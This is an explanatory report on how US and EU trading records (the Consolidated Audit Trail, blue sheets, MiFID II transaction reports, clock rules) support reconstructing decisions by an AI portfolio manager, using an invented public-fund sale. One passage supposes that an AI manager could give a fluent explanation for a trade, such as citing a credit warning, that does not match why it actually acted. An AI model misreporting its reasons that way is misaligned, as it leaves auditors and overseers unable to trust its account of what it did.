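# Audit trails and the reconstruction of algorithmic trading decisions

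## What does it mean to reconstruct a trading decision?

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of events that lets a later reader establish who did what and when. Securities law requires brokers, exchanges and trading firms to keep such records of their orders and trades. Reconstructing a trading decision means working backwards through these records from a trade to the order behind it, then to the person or program that placed the order and, if the records go that far, to the reasons for placing it.

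Regulators depend on these records because nearly all trading is now electronic, fast and spread over many venues, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explains in its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails and Data Sources* (2026). The SEC uses the records to watch for abuse, bring cases and reconstruct what happened on a disorderly day. Its main source for orders that cross markets is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database that links the events of each order in listed shares and options across exchanges and brokers.

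Lawmakers designed most of these records with human traders and conventional programs in mind. An AI manager, by contrast, is an AI system that uses one or more language models to decide what a fund buys and sells. Xia, You and colleagues (2026) surveyed 185 studies in *Agentic Trading* and counted 80 in which a system produced trades or portfolio changes that researchers then tested on past data, in simulation, on a benchmark or live. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) describes a live deployment in which no human intervened in any trading decision. Over 619 runs, the system made 1,632 logged calls to language models from two vendors, switching automatically between them when a service failed. Such a manager is partly random and changes often, which makes its past decisions harder to reconstruct.

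### An invented example

This example and its figures are invented. A public fund holds $50 billion for a country's citizens, and an AI manager runs the portfolio. At 10:14 one morning, the manager cuts the fund's holding in a bank from 3% of the portfolio to 1%, which means selling $1 billion of shares. A broker sells them over the rest of the day. By the close, the bank's share price has fallen 3%. Six months later, the public auditor, the official who examines the state's accounts, asks what happened at 10:14 and why.

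The citizens in this case cannot withdraw their money if they dislike how the fund handles it, as a private investor usually can, and the auditor answers to them. If the best available explanation is that the model produced a sell order, they cannot tell whether a bad outcome came from a reasonable judgment, a software fault or a breach of the fund's rules.

### From a decision to a trade

An order is an instruction to buy or sell. The fund sends its order to a broker, a firm that handles orders for clients, and the broker passes it to an exchange, which matches buyers with sellers. The SEC's *Understanding Order Types*, a bulletin for investors, describes the two basic types. A market order trades immediately at the best price available. A limit order trades only at a stated price or better, so it may never trade.

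The order book holds limit orders that have not yet traded. *A Deterministic Limit Order Book Simulator with Hawkes-Driven Order Flow* (2025) gives the standard definition: buy orders (bids) on one side, highest price first, and sell orders (asks) on the other, lowest price first, with earlier orders ahead of later ones at the same price. The spread is the gap between the best bid and the best ask, and the depth is the volume at each price.

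Suppose the order book for the bank's shares holds bids for 20,000 shares at $50.00, 30,000 at $49.98 and 50,000 at $49.95. A market order to sell 60,000 shares uses up the bids at the first two prices and sells the last 10,000 shares at $49.95. The best bid is now five cents lower, although nobody has learned anything new about the bank.

The fund wants to sell about 20 million shares, far more than this book could absorb, so an execution algorithm splits this parent order into many small child orders and sends them to market over several hours. A common method targets the volume-weighted average price (VWAP). The algorithm sells more when trading is heavy and less when it is light, so that the fund's average price is close to the market's average for the period.

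Splitting softens the effect on the price but does not remove it. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, measured what remains, using records of every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019. They found that the average price move grows with the square root of the parent order's size:

I ≈ c × σ × √(Q / V)

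Here I is the average price move, Q the size of the parent order, V the stock's daily trading volume, σ its daily volatility (the typical size of a day's price move) and c a constant that averaged 0.84 across stocks. The fitted exponent averaged 0.489 over 2,299 stock samples, so an order four times as large moves the price about twice as far. A simulation with a true exponent of exactly one half also gave 0.489, so the small shortfall from one half comes from the estimation method.

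The formula gives the auditor a rough estimate of how far the sale should have moved the price. If $4 billion of the bank's shares change hands on an ordinary day and σ is 2%, the fund's sale is a quarter of a day's volume, and the expected fall is 0.84 × 2% × √0.25, or about 0.8%. The price actually fell 3%. Some of the difference may come from whatever news prompted the manager to sell, since other investors had the same news. But 0.8% is an average over many sales in Tokyo, so the auditor cannot tell from it how much of the fall this particular sale caused.

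### Programs that execute and programs that decide

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), the technical standard on algorithmic trading known as RTS 6, distinguishes between two kinds of algorithm. An investment decision algorithm determines which instrument to buy or sell. An order execution algorithm generates and submits the orders once a person or another program has made that decision. In the bank sale, the AI manager decided to sell two thirds of the holding, and the broker's VWAP program chose the timing and size of each child order. The two programs belong to different organisations, which keep separate records.

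The European Securities and Markets Authority's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) treats trading as algorithmic if a computer determines any feature of an order beyond the venue that receives it, even when a trader must approve the order before it goes out. Its examples include automated portfolio rebalancing and automated order slicing. A program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity falls outside the definition, provided that the execution is not algorithmic either. An investigator therefore cannot conclude from a human approval in the log that a human chose the bank, the amount or the moment.

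### What an AI manager is made of

A language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, according to the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The vendor of a closed model keeps the weights private, so the fund sends text to the vendor's computers and receives text back. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights.

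The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt is the text given to the model. It includes the system prompt, which holds standing instructions such as the fund's investment limits. The context window is the most text the model can consider at once. The *Glossary* from Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, compares the context window to working memory and distinguishes it from the far larger body of text used in training.

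The model produces its output one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. After the manager has written "reduce the bank to", for example, the next token might be "1" with probability 70%, "2" with probability 20% and something else otherwise. At 10:14 the draw gave "1". A second run on the identical prompt might give "2", and the fund would sell half as much. A setting called temperature controls how much the output varies; the University of Virginia's glossary associates low values with focused, more deterministic answers and high values with varied ones.

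A model only produces text, so it needs tools to act. It writes a request in an agreed format, for example to fetch a price, search the news or submit an order, and the surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the context. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as large language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Many agents also have memory, in the form of notes that they save outside the context window and load later.

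When the context window fills up, the software may replace earlier text with a summary, which Anthropic calls compaction, or delete the raw results of old tool calls. Anthropic warns that careless compaction can discard details whose importance emerges only later. The model retrieved a news report in full at 9:30, but by 10:14 it may have had only a summary, in which case a copy of the report would not show the auditor of the bank sale what the model was working from.

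The manager therefore consists of more than its model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise describes AI systems in general as one or more models combined with other components. A change to the system prompt, a tool or a stored note can change a trade even if the model's weights stay the same.

### Four questions

"What happened at 10:14 and why?" contains at least four questions:

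1. What happened in the market?
2. Who, or which system, acted?
3. Which version of that system acted, and on what information?
4. Why did it choose that action?

Each needs different records, and a real error shows how much they differ. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), which fined the firm £27.8 million, the trader typed the amount into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the value. This created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. Automatic blocks stopped $255 billion of it, and the remaining $189 billion went to a VWAP algorithm, which began to sell. Further controls suspended 242 of the orders. By the time the trader cancelled the rest at 09:10, fourteen minutes after placing the order, the firm had sold $1.4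 billion of shares on exchanges in 13 countries.

Order and trade records can establish which shares were sold, where, at what minute and at what price. They also show that an index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the start of the selling. Concluding that the selling caused the fall requires a further inference, and the FCA carefully writes that the incident "coincided with" the drop.

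To find out who acted, an investigator needs identifiers that connect each order to a person, a client or a program. Under RTS 6, a firm should know at all times which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for an order, so that it can withdraw the right orders in an emergency. Transaction reports, which are part of the records required by the EU's MiFID II, must also identify the person or algorithm behind an investment decision. The UK handbook reproduces this rule as the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*. Without such links, an investigator has to guess. Sato and Kanazawa had unusually rich data that identified individual traders, but no field linked child orders to their parent. They assumed that successive market orders from one trader in the same direction belonged together. That assumption is good enough for an average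 over millions of orders, but hardly for an audit finding about one sale.

Trade data do not record which version of a system was running at a particular moment or what information was available. Two facts of this kind mattered a great deal in the Citigroup case. When markets became volatile at the start of the COVID pandemic, the firm had loosened a control that suspends live orders, and it had not reviewed the setting since. The warning on the trader's screen contained 711 messages, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The European Commission requires firms to record when a material change to software was made, who made it, who approved it and what it was. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a similar ledger for language models, covering data, training, deployment and approvals.

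A history of changes does not show what information the system had when it made a decision. The deployment in *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* stored the model's full response to every call but stored the complete input message only from 12 April onwards, so its developers can rerun only the decisions made after that date. For the bank sale, the auditor would want the prompt, the tool results and the stored notes as they were at 10:14.

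The reason for a choice is the hardest thing to recover. Citigroup's sell orders would have looked the same in the market if the trader had meant to sell $444 billion of shares. The error was that the trader typed a different amount from the one intended, and the order contains only the typed amount. Investigators can at least question a trader and read the trader's messages.

An AI manager also gives reasons for its decisions, often fluently. Xia and colleagues note that structured logs of those decisions are needed to make sure the explanations match what the system did. The explanation is itself sampled text, so the manager could write that it sold its position in the bank because of a credit warning when it would have sold without the warning.

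Most proposals for auditing AI agents don't try to recover the reasons for a decision. *Auditable Agents* (2026) separates accountability, the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility, from auditability, the system property that makes accountability possible. It divides auditability into five parts: whether an investigator can recover the actions, the records cover the agent's whole life cycle, someone can check the actions against policy, responsibility is traceable, and the evidence is intact. An agent could meet all five without the records showing why it preferred one permitted trade to another. In the bank sale, investigators might know that the manager was allowed to go to 1%, and who had approved its use, but not why it didn't stay at 3%. One way to look for the reason is to run the recorded inputs through the same system again, with and without the credit warning,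 and compare the decisions. The fund must have kept both the inputs and the system for this to be possible.

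## What do US trading records capture?

US trading records began as a way to find out who had made a trade. For several decades, brokers filled in questionnaires, called blue sheets after the colour of the forms, for the SEC and the self-regulatory organisations (SROs), the exchanges and industry bodies that police their own members. As trading volumes grew in the late 1980s, the regulators replaced the paper forms with a standard electronic format that they still use, the electronic blue sheet (EBS), according to the SEC's concept release of April 2026.

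A blue sheet lists the trades a broker executed, with the security, price, quantity and account. It omits orders that never traded, so it is nearly useless for detecting spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Suppose a trader wants to buy 2,000 shares of the bank cheaply. The trader bids $49.97 and then offers 100,000 shares at $50.03. Other traders see what looks like heavy selling and lower their prices, and one of them sells the trader 2,000 shares at $49.97. The trader then cancels the large offer. The blue sheet shows only the purchase of 2,000 shares at $49.97, and an honest purchase would look the same. To suspect spoofing, an investigator needs the cancelled order and its timing.

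Regulators started to collect orders in 1996. A settlement with the SEC required the National Association of Securities Dealers, now the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), to build the Order Audit Trail System (OATS), a chronological record of orders and trades in Nasdaq-listed shares. OATS later expanded to shares traded over the counter and to all exchange-listed shares. A similar settlement in 2000 led a group of options exchanges to build their own audit trail.

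These systems did not form a single record of the market. An investigator can join two sets of records only if they share a field that identifies a single order. The SEC observed in 2016 that some sources shared no such field, so staff had to link records by hand or could not link them accurately at all.

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, nearly $1 trillion of stock market value briefly disappeared. Schiffrin (2025) argues in *The SEC Must Not Kill The CAT* that the SEC took months to reconstruct the day because it lacked tools and data, and calls the crash the impetus for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). That may overstate the crash's role, because the SEC proposed the CAT only 20 days later, on 26 May 2010, according to the timeline on its *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* page, so work on it had probably begun before the crash. The SEC itself gave a broader reason for the CAT, the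 speed and spread of electronic trading.

In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the self-regulatory organizations (SROs) to design a consolidated audit trail (CAT). The SEC approved their plan in 2016, and brokers joined in phases under an April 2020 order. FINRA retired its Order Audit Trail System (OATS) in September 2021. On 15 July 2024 the SROs told the SEC that the CAT was fully in place. The CAT is now regulators' only source of order-level information across markets.

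### How the CAT links an order

Rule 613 requires exchanges and brokers to report each order's receipt or origination, routing, modification, cancellation and execution, and the later allocation of shares to accounts. A report on a new order gives the time, the reporting firm, an order identifier and the order's material terms, which include the symbol, side, size, price, order type and any special handling instructions.

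The 2016 plan tracks an order across firms through what it calls a daisy chain, rather than a single number that stays with the order from start to finish. Each firm numbers the order in its own system. When a firm passes the order on, it also sends the next firm a number for that transfer, and both firms report the transfer number to the CAT. The company that runs the database matches the two reports, does the same for each later transfer, and finally assigns one CAT-Order-ID to everything in the chain. Firms can therefore keep their existing numbering systems, but one wrong or missing number breaks the chain at that point.

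Suppose the bank's shares in the invented sale trade in the US and the fund uses a US broker. The table lists the events for one of the sale's thousands of child orders, with simplified names and identifiers.

| Time | Reporter | Event | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:14:03.120 | Broker | Receives the fund's order to sell 20,000,000 shares | Order P1, account F7 |
| 10:15:20.400 | Broker | Creates a child order to sell 5,000 shares at $50.01 or better | Order C1, parent P1 |
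| 10:15:20.402 | Broker | Routes the child order to an exchange | Order C1, leg R1 |
| 10:15:20.403 | Exchange | Accepts the child order | Leg R1, order X1 |
| 10:15:20.950 | Exchange | Executes 2,000 shares at $50.01 | Order X1 and the buyer's order |
| 10:17:45.101 | Exchange | Cancels the remaining 3,000 shares | Order X1 |
| 16:20:00 | Broker | Allocates the day's sales to the fund | Account F7 |

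An investigator who starts from the trade at 10:15:20.950 can trace it back through X1, R1 and C1 to the parent order P1 and account F7. The broker reports this link between child and parent to the CAT, whereas Sato and Kanazawa had to infer it in their Tokyo data. The chain also includes the 3,000 shares that never traded, which a blue sheet would leave out.

The allocation in the last row may not be linked to a particular order or execution, because a 2016 SEC relief order lets brokers report allocations by account without that link. If the fund had sold the same stock through two parent orders that day, the allocation report alone would not show which shares came from which order.

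Brokers also sometimes combine several clients' orders into a single order, which the SEC calls a representative order, and send it to market. Investigators need a further link from it to each client's order. The SEC's April 2026 release lists this linkage among the requirements it has already changed, along with the reporting of spoken activity on exchange floors and of some electronic requests for quotes. The CAT therefore covers the ordinary electronic path of an order better than less standard paths.

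### How precise are the times?

The plan requires timestamps in milliseconds, or in finer units if the firm's system already records them. A later relief order lets firms truncate timestamps to nanoseconds. Manual events need a time only to the second.

A precise timestamp can still be inaccurate. Brokers must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official US time, and exchanges within 100 microseconds. In the table, the broker routes the order one millisecond before the exchange accepts it. If the broker's clock were 40 milliseconds fast, the CAT would show the exchange accepting the order before the broker sent it. In this case, the investigator can still get the right sequence from the linkage, because an exchange can accept an order only after it has been sent.

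The linkage does not help with two unrelated orders from different brokers, whose clocks may legally differ by up to 100 milliseconds. An investigator may therefore be unable to tell from the brokers' records which program reacted first to a price move, however precise the timestamps are. If both orders went to the same exchange, the sequence in which it received them is much more reliable, but that sequence also depends on how long each order took to get there.

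Investigators also have to wait for the data. Under the plan, brokers and exchanges report by 8:00 a.m. Eastern time on the next trading day. The operator checks and links the records by noon and sends errors back. Firms must correct them by 8:00 a.m. on the third trading day after the trade, and regulators should have the corrected data by 8:00 a.m. on the fifth, which for a Monday sale is the following Monday. Some of these details may have changed since 2016. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that the SEC let the operators scale back certain requirements in September 2025, and the April 2026 release invites comments on the processing timelines.

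A week's delay in reporting is harmless for an audit six months later, but the CAT cannot serve as a live monitor because reports are not due until the next morning. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system* (2026) reports a contrary claim from the advocacy group Better Markets, whose director of securities policy said that the SEC could use the CAT to watch the whole market in real time.

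### Whose order was it?

F7 in the table is only the broker's own label for the account. If the fund also traded through a second broker, that broker would use a different label, and an investigator could not tell from the labels that both accounts belonged to the same client.

The CAT Customer ID (CCID) lets regulators follow one customer across brokers. For an individual, the broker converts the person's taxpayer number into a scrambled code, and a separate part of the CAT converts that code again to produce the CCID. The same taxpayer number always produces the same CCID, whichever broker the person uses, and the CAT does not hold the number itself.

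The original plan would have stored much more about each customer, but the SEC cut it back in steps. In March 2020, it exempted the SROs from collecting individuals' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025, it did the same for the names, addresses and years of birth of Americans. Its order of 13 January 2026 made both exemptions permanent and extended them to data on foreign individuals, legal entities and people authorised to trade for an account, as well as to employer identification numbers. The order also requires deleting customer data already in the database, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Approves Tamer Stock Audit Trail for Privacy*.

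The CAT can still show that one customer sold 20 million shares, but a regulator who wants the customer's name usually has to look in the electronic blue sheets. This older system has therefore become more important than the SEC expected in 2016. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a trade group for brokers and other financial firms, nevertheless argues in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* for retiring blue sheets for shares and listed options. Having two systems report the same trades is wasteful, but if regulators gave up the blue sheets after taking names out of the CAT, they would need another quick way to ask a broker who a customer is.

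A client as big as the fund also has a large-trader identifier. A separate SEC rule requires anyone with discretion over trades of at least 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month, to register as a large trader. The bank sale alone is 50 times the daily dollar threshold. The SEC issues the identifier to the trader, who gives it to its brokers, and they include it in their blue sheets. The identifier belongs to the organisation that controls the trading, so it would be the same whether a person or an AI manager had chosen the bank.

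### What the CAT leaves out

The table begins at 10:14:03, when the broker receives the order and the decision has already been made. Rule 613 applies to exchanges and brokers, and the fund is neither, so it reports nothing about what happened inside its own systems. The CAT records would be the same if the manager had run three times and given three different answers, or if a member of staff had changed 2% to 1% before releasing the order.

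Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) reports have no field for the reason for an investment, the model's name, its prompt or the news it was given. The SEC has never asked human portfolio managers to report their reasons to the CAT either.

The CAT covers the broker's VWAP program, but its records identify the program only loosely. When a broker passes an order from one part of the firm to another, Rule 613 requires the broker to report the identity and nature of the receiving desk. The special handling instructions may also indicate how the client wanted the order executed. The auditor might learn from these records that the electronic trading desk handled the sale and aimed for the average price. But Rule 613 does not require the broker to identify the algorithm or its version, and it has no counterpart to the EU's rule on identifying the decision-maker.

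A firm could partly make up for this by giving each program its own account, so that the account identifier also identified the program. But this would be voluntary, and after a software update the old and new versions would trade under the same identifier. The auditor would do better to ask for the broker's internal records, which the broker must preserve under separate SEC rules. The auditor would probably have to start with those records anyway, because only the SEC and the SROs have access to the CAT.

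### Scale and cost

The 2016 plan projected that the CAT would take in about 58 billion records a day, or 14.6 trillion a year. In 2024 it took in 154 trillion events, more than ten times as many. The SEC had estimated the system's annual running cost at $55.8 million. The SROs initially approved a 2025 budget of over $248 million, and the SEC attributes part of the increase to the extra storage, processing and message traffic.

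SEC Chairman Paul Atkins has said that the costs "have ballooned beyond belief", as Randall reports. The total has more than quadrupled, but the volume of records has grown faster. The original estimate works out at about $3.80 per million records, while dividing the 2025 budget by the 2024 volume gives about $1.60. The comparison is rough because the second figure mixes two years, but it suggests that the forecast was wrong mainly about how many records trading systems would produce, and much less about the cost of processing each one. Longer trading hours, which several venues want, could increase the volume again.

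Savings have already cut the 2026 budget to roughly $156 million, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026). It has been harder to settle who should pay. The SROs proposed a revised funding model in September 2025, and the SEC approved it with modifications in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026). A Federal Register notice (2026) set out a fee under this model on the brokers who execute trades for buyers and sellers, to recover the budgeted costs from May to December 2026.

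### The SEC's plan to take over

On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613 and run the CAT itself. The Federal Register published the proposal four days later as *Restructuring the Governance and Funding Model of the Consolidated Audit Trail*. A new Rule 17a-26 would require exchanges and brokers to report substantially the same information directly to the SEC or to a body it designates. Congressional appropriations would replace the industry fees that fund the system. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

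The proposal would also write clock rules into federal regulation. Most business clocks would have to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, and clocks used only for manual orders and allocation reports within one second. Firms would check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the synchronisation logs for at least three years. An investigator with two conflicting timestamps could use these logs to look up how far each clock had drifted.

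Much of the industry wants the change. In its June 2026 comment letter, SIFMA (2026) asked the SEC to end the current funding model immediately and to include the full cost of the CAT in its annual budget request. The group blames the present structure, in which the SROs run the system jointly, for insular decisions and cost overruns. Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports that the group also supports the November proposal. FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq, Cboe and MEMX all favoured appropriations when the SEC asked for views in April. Their agreement is some evidence that the joint structure has worked badly, but exchanges and brokers also have an obvious interest in no longer paying for the system. Nasdaq and Cboe also asked for equal data access for all SROs, which need the data to police their own markets.

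The main privacy objection has come from the American Securities Association, a trade group. Its president, Chris Iacovella, called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" that exposed Americans to warrantless surveillance and to foreign hackers. The removal of names and addresses answers much of this objection, since a thief would now get trading histories under coded identifiers. But someone who already knew a few of a customer's trades might be able to find the matching code and read the rest of the history. The association also welcomed a plan to move the whole database into a government agency, which seems at odds with its complaint about surveillance.

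Arguing for investor protection, Better Markets (2026) wrote in its letter on the concept release that the SEC had used the CAT to find misconduct it could not otherwise have uncovered, and that abolishing the system would leave regulators blind now that OATS is gone. It agrees that the SEC should be in charge but worries that Congress might not provide the money. The proposal also says that uncertainty over appropriations could disrupt the CAT, and that a shortfall could leave it competing with the SEC's other programmes for funding. According to NJTODAY.NEWS, Better Markets wants a funding source in place before the takeover and no further cuts to what firms must report.

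The dispute is mostly over who pays for the CAT, who controls it and how much customer information it should hold. The SEC says it is still considering other changes to reporting but has chosen to deal with governance and funding first. Even if it adopts the proposal in full, the record of the bank sale would still begin when the broker received the order.

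## What do European trading records capture?

Under European law, investment firms report each completed transaction to a supervisor by the end of the next working day. Records of orders, including those that never traded, stay with firms and trading venues, which must keep them for five years and hand them over on request. The EU therefore has no counterpart to the CAT, which receives orders from across the US market by the next morning. But European records include two codes that the CAT lacks, one for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and one for the person or algorithm that handled its execution.

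The duties come from MiFID II and its companion regulation, MiFIR, with details set out in numbered technical standards. RTS 22 sets the content of transaction reports, RTS 24 covers the order data that venues keep, and RTS 25 deals with clocks. RTS 6, the standard on algorithmic trading, requires the fastest firms to keep a stricter record of their orders.

### Who reports a transaction

One sale can produce several reports because more than one firm can count as executing it. RTS 22, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), treats a firm as executing a transaction if it passes on a client's order, carries the order out, trades for itself or chooses the investment under a discretionary mandate, which is a client's standing permission to decide without asking each time. Under MiFIR's title on *Transaction Reporting* (2016), the firm can file the report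 itself or have a specialised reporting service or the trading venue file it. Guidelines from ESMA (2016) put the deadline at 23:59:59 local time on the next working day.

Each firm reports to the supervisor in its home country, which can pass the report to other supervisors. If a Paris broker sells the bank's shares in Frankfurt, the French supervisor receives the report and passes it to the German one.

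Transaction reports include the full names and birth dates of individual clients, the kind of data the SEC has removed from the CAT. Organisations appear under a legal entity identifier (LEI), a standard 20-character code. A supervisor who saw the fund's LEI in a report could look up the fund without asking the broker.

### The bank sale in a transaction report

Suppose the bank's shares trade on an EU exchange and the fund sells them through an EU broker. The fund invests its own money and is not an investment firm, so it reports nothing. The broker reports the sale, but it didn't choose which shares to sell. The FCA's copy of Article 8 of RTS 22 allows a firm to fill in the decision field only if it made the decision on its own behalf or for a client under a discretionary mandate, so the broker leaves the field blank.

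Now suppose the fund hires an investment firm, which runs the AI manager under a discretionary mandate and uses the same broker. This firm must file its own report and identify the algorithm that made the decision. The table below compares the two reports. The codes in it are invented.

| Field | Fund runs the AI manager: broker's report | Investment firm runs the AI manager: that firm's report |
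|---|---|---|
| Seller | The fund's LEI | The fund's LEI |
| Investment decision within firm (field 57) | Blank | AIMANAGER07 |
| Execution within firm (field 59) | VWAP03, the broker's algorithm | The firm's own person or program that chose the broker's algorithm |

The AI manager made the same decision in both cases, but supervisors receive a code for it only in the second, because whether the manager appears in the reports depends on the legal arrangement around it. For a public fund that runs its own manager, the European transaction report contains no more information about the decision than the CAT does.

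Even in the second case, the investment firm's report does not identify the VWAP program. According to ESMA (2020), a firm that uses another firm's algorithm reports whoever is primarily responsible internally for using it and leaves out the other firm's code for it. An investigator who wants to identify both programs must also find the broker's report. That report may not mention the fund, because brokers report their direct client and ESMA does not expect them to find out whom that client is acting for.

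The two firms could instead agree that the broker will report for both. The investment firm would then have to give the broker the client's details and the code identifying the decision-maker, among other things. The FCA's *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2026) counted only 138 UK firms that received orders under such agreements in 2025, down from 164 the year before.

### What an algorithm code can and cannot show

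The European Commission required the codes because people or algorithms that make investment decisions may be responsible for market abuse. A supervisor could use the codes to find every transaction under AIMANAGER07 and see whether the manager sold shares in other banks that morning, or sold the same bank's shares for other clients. A search for the broker's VWAP03 code would similarly bring up the execution program's other sales, which would help if the supervisor suspected that the program had traded too fast.

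Like a CAT report, the code shows nothing about how the algorithm reached its decision.

The record can also omit a person's part in the trade. If a person and an algorithm both shape the execution, the firm uses preset criteria to decide which is primarily responsible and reports only that one. When it reports an algorithm, ESMA tells it to leave blank the field for the country of the branch that supervises the responsible person. An auditor would have to ask the firm who was monitoring the algorithm.

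RTS 22 calls for "unique, robust and consistent identifiers", but it is unclear what counts as one algorithm when a firm can change a manager's behaviour by editing its system prompt. After such an edit, one firm might assign a new code, while another might keep the old one because the strategy had not changed.

Some evidence suggests that firms draw these lines differently. In 2016 Coombs studied Germany's high-frequency trading law, which inspired much of RTS 6, through 15 individual and group interviews with compliance officers, IT staff and regulators. *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II* reports that Coombs found "creative interpretation" of the rules was common, particularly in the tagging of algorithms, and made firms inconsistent with one another. Some small firms openly broke the law because they did not understand algorithms that other companies had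 built for them. A fund that rents its model from a vendor could easily be in the same position.

Fifteen interviews cannot establish how often tags are wrong, and they took place before the EU-wide rules applied. *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II* gives a more favourable picture of the later regime. Its 19 interviewees, including three regulators, mostly said in 2021 that firms were making their best efforts to comply with RTS 6, although some staff lacked knowledge of algorithms and coding. Using the codes to follow one program within one firm would be reasonable after asking how the firm assigns them, but using them to count algorithms across firms would be much riskier.

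### The orders that stay with firms and venues

A transaction report covers only completed trades, so an investigator would need the venue's order records under RTS 24 or the broker's own records to find the cancelled part of the fund's child order.

The European trading venue Equiduct collects the identifiers for these records in two parts (Equiduct, 2023). Each order message contains short numerical codes for the client, the investment decision-maker and whoever handles execution, where applicable. The broker separately sends a file that translates these codes into full identifiers. For example, 15485863 might stand for VWAP03. The file must arrive by 4 a.m. on the next trading day. A trader's national identity number is therefore never sent with the order, but the order record is of little use to an investigator without the translation file.

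Reusing a short code for a different algorithm could make an old order appear to come from the wrong program. Equiduct guards against this by giving each short code's translation a start date and refusing changes to valid translations older than the previous trading day. Members can enter a placeholder when they don't yet know an identifier and replace it later, so an investigator should check that they replaced it.

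For the fund's child order, the venue would hold the fund's LEI, the VWAP program's code and a flag for algorithmic trading. It would have no code for the AI manager, because Equiduct asks for a decision-maker only when the member trades as principal (in its own name) rather than as the client's agent.

An investigator can match a broker's order record to the venue's by using the firm's order number and the number that the venue gave the order. The list in Better Regulation's *Record keeping of transactions and order processing* (2020), a copy of the UK rules, includes both numbers, along with identifiers for the responsible trader and algorithm.

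Completed trades can also be linked by a code that the venue assigns to each trade and that the firms on both sides should copy into their transaction reports. The FCA found a matching rate of 87% in a sample from the second quarter of 2026, up from 83% a year earlier. Where there is no match, an investigator would have to rely on the time, price and quantity. Venues and firms disagree about the cause. Many firms blame the venues' inconsistent formats and want a single standard, but venues say a standard format would disrupt their systems.

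The main drawback of leaving order data with trading venues is delay. A US regulator who suspects spoofing across five exchanges can search one database, but a European supervisor has to request the data from each venue, possibly through supervisors in other countries, and then combine it. European investigators therefore need some reason for suspicion before they see the cancelled orders that would reveal spoofing.

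### High-frequency firms and their clocks

High-frequency firms trade for themselves with very fast algorithms. Article 28 of RTS 6 (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, 2017) requires them to record the details of every order in a standard format immediately after submitting it, and to keep the record for five years. The format includes the exact time of the decision to deal, so the record can start slightly before the order. It also includes a code identifying the decision-maker, which can be up to 50 characters long for an algorithm.

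ESMA's *Record-keeping obligations of HFT firms* (2017) limits the special format to a firm's own algorithmic trading in liquid instruments on a trading venue. The format doesn't apply to the fund's sale, although it might apply to some of the firms that bought the shares.

RTS 6 also requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a surveillance system that can "read, replay and analyse" past orders and transactions. A compliance officer could use it to replay the 10:14 sale order by order, but this would not rerun the algorithm.

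The value of playback depends on how precise the timestamps are. According to ESMA's 2017 answer, RTS 25 required timestamps of one microsecond (a millionth of a second) or finer for high-frequency activity and one millisecond or finer for other algorithmic trading. EconoTimes' *ESMA Revises EU Market Guidance as It Removes Obsolete Q&As* (2026) reports that ESMA changed several of its market-structure answers in October 2026, so these figures need checking before they are applied to a current case.

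Suppose the fund's child order trades at 10:15:20.950000. A high-frequency firm sees the trade and cancels its own bid 80 microseconds later, at 10:15:20.950080. But its clock is 200 microseconds slow, so it records the cancellation at 10:15:20.949880. In the combined records, the firm appears to have cancelled its bid 120 microseconds before the fund's sale. An investigator might suspect that the firm knew about the sale in advance, when it had only reacted to it.

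As with US records, the venue's own timestamps would show which order came first only if both orders were on the same venue. Otherwise, the investigator should draw no conclusion about which came first if the possible clock error is larger than the gap between the recorded times.

### What supervisors may ask about an algorithm

Article 17(2) of MiFID II also lets the home supervisor require a firm to describe its algorithmic trading strategies and give details of its system's parameters or limits, its main compliance and risk controls, and its testing. The supervisor can demand this regularly or as a one-off, and can request further information at any time.

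For the bank sale, the limits would probably be more useful than the strategy description. If the firm had barred its AI manager from cutting any holding by more than half in one day, an investigator could see at once that the cut from 3% to 1% broke the rule. A description such as "the manager reduces holdings when credit risk rises" would fit a cut to 2% as well as one to 1%. The firm might also write the description months after the sale, when the manager could have changed, so the supervisor would need to compare it with the change records that RTS 6 requires.

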